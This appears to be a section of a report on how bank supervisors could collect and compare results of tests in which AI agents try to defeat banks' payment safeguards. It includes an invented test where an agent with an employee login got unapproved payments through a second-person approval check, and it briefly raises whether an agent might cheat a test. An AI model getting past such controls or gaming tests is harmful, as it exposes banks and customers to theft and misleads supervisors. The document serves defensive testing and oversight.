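Supervisors learn much more from test results than from a statement that a safeguard exists, although the results are less flattering to the bank. A bank that reports two stray payments in a test of its kill switch has found a problem it can fix. If it reported only that "there is a kill switch", the problem would stay hidden.

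### The case for each approach

A deadline makes it hard for a bank's management to put off the work. A written plan also gives the supervisor something to check later, and collecting many plans at once can expose gaps that no bank would see alone. But a plan can become paperwork that takes up the staff who should be fixing flaws. The ECB's decision to postpone its questionnaire suggests it saw this risk.

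Under the British approach, banks may speak more frankly because an admission does not lead straight to a formal order, and supervisors can change their advice quickly as models improve. But informal advice is easier to ignore, particularly when following it is expensive. Khaleej Times reports that bare metal recovery costs a great deal to build and maintain, and a bank has little commercial reason to pay for a system it may never use. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the banks that need it most are building it.

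American regulators are trying to learn how banks use agents before writing rules, which makes sense for a technology that changes every few months. Their questions also address what can go wrong inside a bank more directly than a general plan would. But banks describe their own controls, so supervisors may not hear about a problem that a bank has not looked for.

The supervisors' approaches differ less than they seem to. The ECB relies on existing law, and the *ESA statement on frontier AI models* (2026) lists actions that firms "may implement". The Bank of England can still request a CBEST test and plans a resilience stress test for 2027. Smaller European banks may soon face demands like the ECB's, since the briefing on Mondaq predicts that national supervisors will follow its example. Under any of these approaches, supervisors would learn more if banks attached test results to the information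 they already send.

### What a useful test report contains

A test result is useful to a supervisor only if the report explains what the testers did. The table below gives an example of such a report for an invented bank. The testers gave an agent an ordinary employee's login and told it to send a payment that no second person had approved.

| Item | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Safeguard | Approval by a second employee for payments above €10,000 |
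| Model and version | Model X, version of 2 November 2026 |
| Harness | Standard security tools, an eight-hour limit for each attempt, no human help |
| Access given | An employee's login and a description of the payment system, in an isolated copy |
| Protections relaxed | The developer's cyber filters and the bank's account lockout were off |
| Attempts and successes | 40 attempts, 3 successes (7.5%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 20%) |
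| Failures | The approval check stopped 22 attempts, and 15 ran out of time before reaching it |
| Whether staff noticed | They noticed one of the three successes, after 50 minutes. They did not know about the test |
| Possible loss | Up to €200,000 a day from one account, before any recovery |
| Cause and fix | The system accepted an approval meant for another payment. The fix is due on 15 January 2027 |
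| Retest | 1 February 2027 |

The model's version matters because a newer version may do much better. The access granted and the protections relaxed for the test show which obstacles a real attacker would still face. In this example, an outsider would first have to obtain the employee's login, and the account lockout might have ended some attempts early.

### How "93% blocked" would mislead

The bank could summarise the same test as "93% blocked", since 37 of 40 attempts failed. The figure is correct but overstates how well the approval check worked, because 15 of the attempts never reached it. Of the 25 that did, the check stopped 22, or 88%, and let three through. The 95% Wilson interval for the share let through is 4% to 30%.

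The summary also doesn't show how small the test was. The interval for the success rate runs from about 3% to 20%. If an attacker could make ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 23% at the bottom of the interval and 89% at the top. Alert staff might stop the attacker before the tenth attempt, but in this test they missed two of the three successes and noticed the third long after an instant payment would have left the bank.

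The 7.5% figure could also make the bank look weaker than it is. The agent started with a valid login and faced no lockout, so the figure is not the chance that a criminal on the internet could steal money. A fair summary would be that an agent with an employee's login and no lockout sent an unapproved payment in 3 of 40 attempts, and that staff noticed one of them after 50 minutes.

### What a clean retest proves

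Suppose the bank installs the fix and the agent then fails in all 40 new attempts. The interval for the new success rate runs from 0% to about 9%, which overlaps the interval from the first round. If the fix had no effect and the three successes were spread at random over the 80 attempts, all three would fall in the first round about 12% of the time.

About 380 attempts without a success would bring the top of the interval below 1%. They would cost about $64,000 at $168 each, the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run in Zero Energy. The bank can get better evidence for less money by repeating the three successful attempts exactly, then using a simple script to present approvals for the wrong payment. If the system refuses every one, the bank knows it has closed that route. It still needs some new attempts by the agent, because the agent may find another route.

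### Flaws that banks share through a supplier

One flaw in widely used software can expose many banks at once. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system, warned in July that incidents could spread quickly through common technology providers and shared software, CNA reported. Recent outages with no reported attacker show how widely trouble can spread. A Google Cloud outage in October disrupted a number of European financial companies for several hours, and a Microsoft outage in November lasted 24 hours, according to UA.News' *EU may extend financial oversight to AI companies*.

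The ECB found that about one-fifth of cyber incidents at euro-area banks originated with outside providers. According to Politis' *ΕΚΤ*, Buch said about 40% of the disruptions that banks report under DORA were linked to suppliers. The two figures cover different sets of incidents, and a disruption can be linked to a supplier without having started there.

Test reports could help supervisors find common flaws, but only if banks name the affected product and version. If 12 banks each find the same flaw in the same payment software, a supervisor who counts findings will record 12 flaws instead of one. The supervisor may also miss the greater danger, that the same attack would work at all 12 banks. One fix from the supplier would help every bank that installs it.

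A bank that finds such a flaw should normally tell the supplier first, because only the supplier can repair the product. Warning other banks before the fix is ready lets them reduce their exposure by limiting access to the software, but every additional recipient could leak the details. A sensible compromise is to tell the supervisor and affected banks which product to protect and how, without explaining how to exploit the flaw. Buch's letter encouraged banks to exchange information on vulnerabilities through existing secure arrangements.

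Supervisors can also deal with some suppliers directly. Under DORA, EU authorities have designated 19 technology companies as critical to finance, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, and oversee them jointly. No company that specialises in AI is on the list, though officials told a conference in Paris that they expect one to be added. Overseeing an AI company would matter for testing as well as for outages. If most banks search for flaws with the same model, they will probably overlook the same ones, and clean reports would reassure supervisors more than they should.

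### Confidential results that no one can compare

A full test report would help a criminal, so a bank should not send every detail to everyone who needs the result. It could give its supervisor a summary and keep the complete record of the agent's actions on a secure system, where officials can inspect it. Without that record, nobody could check whether the agent cheated or whether the testers counted correctly.

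The public usually learns much less than supervisors, and later. Newmoney reported that a 200-hour attack on a Cypriot bank in the third quarter of 2026 became public only on 2 November. Supervisors may have known about it earlier. The ECB has promised to share the lessons from the action plans with the banks, but has not committed to publishing them.

Supervisors could publish more without exposing any single bank if they combined results across banks. A yearly table could give the number of attempts and successes against each type of safeguard, the access testers started with, and how often staff noticed. The Bank of England's 2025 CBEST review came close to this but left out failed attempts.

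Adding up results requires banks to record them in the same way. They already do this for incidents, because the EU has standard forms (CMS, 2025). Neither the incident rules nor the ECB's July letter provides a form for the results of AI tests. Two banks could therefore report figures that look comparable but come from quite different tests.

Suppose one bank reports that an AI agent got past its safeguards in 3 of 40 attempts, and another reports none in 10. The second bank may have recorded no successes only because it tested less or used a weaker harness. The confidence interval for the agent's success rate there runs from 0% to 28%, wider than the first bank's. A supervisor that ranked the two by success rate would encourage banks to run fewer and easier tests. To compare them fairly, it could ask both to run the same agent at least 40 times with the same access and time limit, and let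 each add harder tests of its own.
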